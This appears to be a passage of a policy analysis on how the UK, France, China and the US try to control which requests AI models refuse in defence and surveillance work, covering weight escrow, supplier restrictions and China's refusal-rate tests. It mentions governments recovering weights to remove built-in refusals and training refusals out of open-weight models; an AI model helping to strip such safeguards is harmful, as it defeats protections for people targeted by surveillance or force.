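British defence contracts may not be ready for a supplier that refuses a request. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) says the ministry's standard conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents, but were not written for training data or model weights. It recommends that a neutral third party hold a copy of the weights, so that the ministry could recover the model if a supplier failed or refused access. Suppliers would also have to give minimum notice before withdrawing or changing a service. Under such terms, Microsoft could not have cut off service to a British unit without notice. If the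 ministry recovered the weights, it could also remove the model's built-in refusals more easily.

The law firm Hogan Lovells gives suppliers the opposite advice in *AI in defence*. It says they should back any restriction they really care about with technical controls, such as permissions and hard constraints. In its hypothetical example, a tool sorts sensor data for the British forces under terms that forbid using it to select targets. Another contractor feeds the tool's results into a second system, and they end up helping to decide where to send a drone. The customer says a person made the decision, and the supplier says its ban was meant to prevent exactly this. If suppliers follow the firm's advice, governments that dislike contractual bans will get limits that are harder to negotiate away.

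The dispute in Washington reached Britain through the supply chain. According to Rosen, the defence ministry gets Claude mainly through Palantir. Rosen warned that allies with Anthropic's models in shared systems might have to remove them if Washington insisted. When a peer asked what Palantir had said about the designation, the minister replied that the ministry was satisfied it had "appropriate assurances" (Coaker, 2026, *Palantir*). As in Paris, the worry was about what Washington might do next rather than about Claude refusing requests.

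### A surveillance ban for Americans only

Amodei was prepared to lose the Pentagon's business rather than allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans, but his terms would have let the same agencies use it to watch everyone else. Neither Anthropic's ban nor the surveillance language OpenAI later negotiated would protect the three hundred campaigners if they lived in Denmark.

Rosen notes that foreign surveillance has caused friction with allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures about American intelligence. *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, by the French AI safety group CeSIA, calls Amodei's demands minimal because they did not exclude spying on the rest of the world. But CeSIA is not a government, and in the statements above, Vautrin, Pollard and Coaker did not ask for the ban to cover their own citizens, though all three spoke about AI suppliers in the months after the break.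 They may have thought it hopeless to ask. Allied agencies also spy on foreigners, and may not want an American company to oppose the practice on principle.

Microsoft's terms are broader. Smith wrote that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country, and it enforced this rule to protect Palestinians, who were neither its customers nor US citizens. So a supplier can protect foreigners, at least when the customer has less leverage over it than the Pentagon has over Anthropic.

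### Refusals that a government orders

China requires AI models to refuse some requests. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that serve the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites the subversion of state power. Technical guidance from 2024 sets a test for this with two banks of at least 500 questions each. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank, which it is meant to refuse, and at most 5% of those in the second, which it is meant to answer. China thus limits both how often a model wrongly answers and how often it wrongly refuses, which few Western buyers have done.

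These refusals protect the state from its citizens. A chatbot that follows the rules should refuse to help write a call to overthrow the government, but the rules don't require it to refuse officials who want files on people who might write one. The measures also exempt organisations that use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not make a model refuse an army's orders. The army could also train any remaining refusals out of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's.

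Rosen reports that Chinese state-affiliated commentators took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that China's own system, which ties civilian technology companies to the military, works better. That system probably does avoid such public disputes, but it also leaves suppliers little room to object.

France, Britain and China have very different governments, but each wants to control what its models refuse. None of the French or British officials complained that models refuse too often. A developer whose model declined some requests could probably still sell to either country if the ministry could inspect the refusals and change them. Those refusals would not stop a minister who could order the model retrained, unless a parliament or a court controlled that decision.
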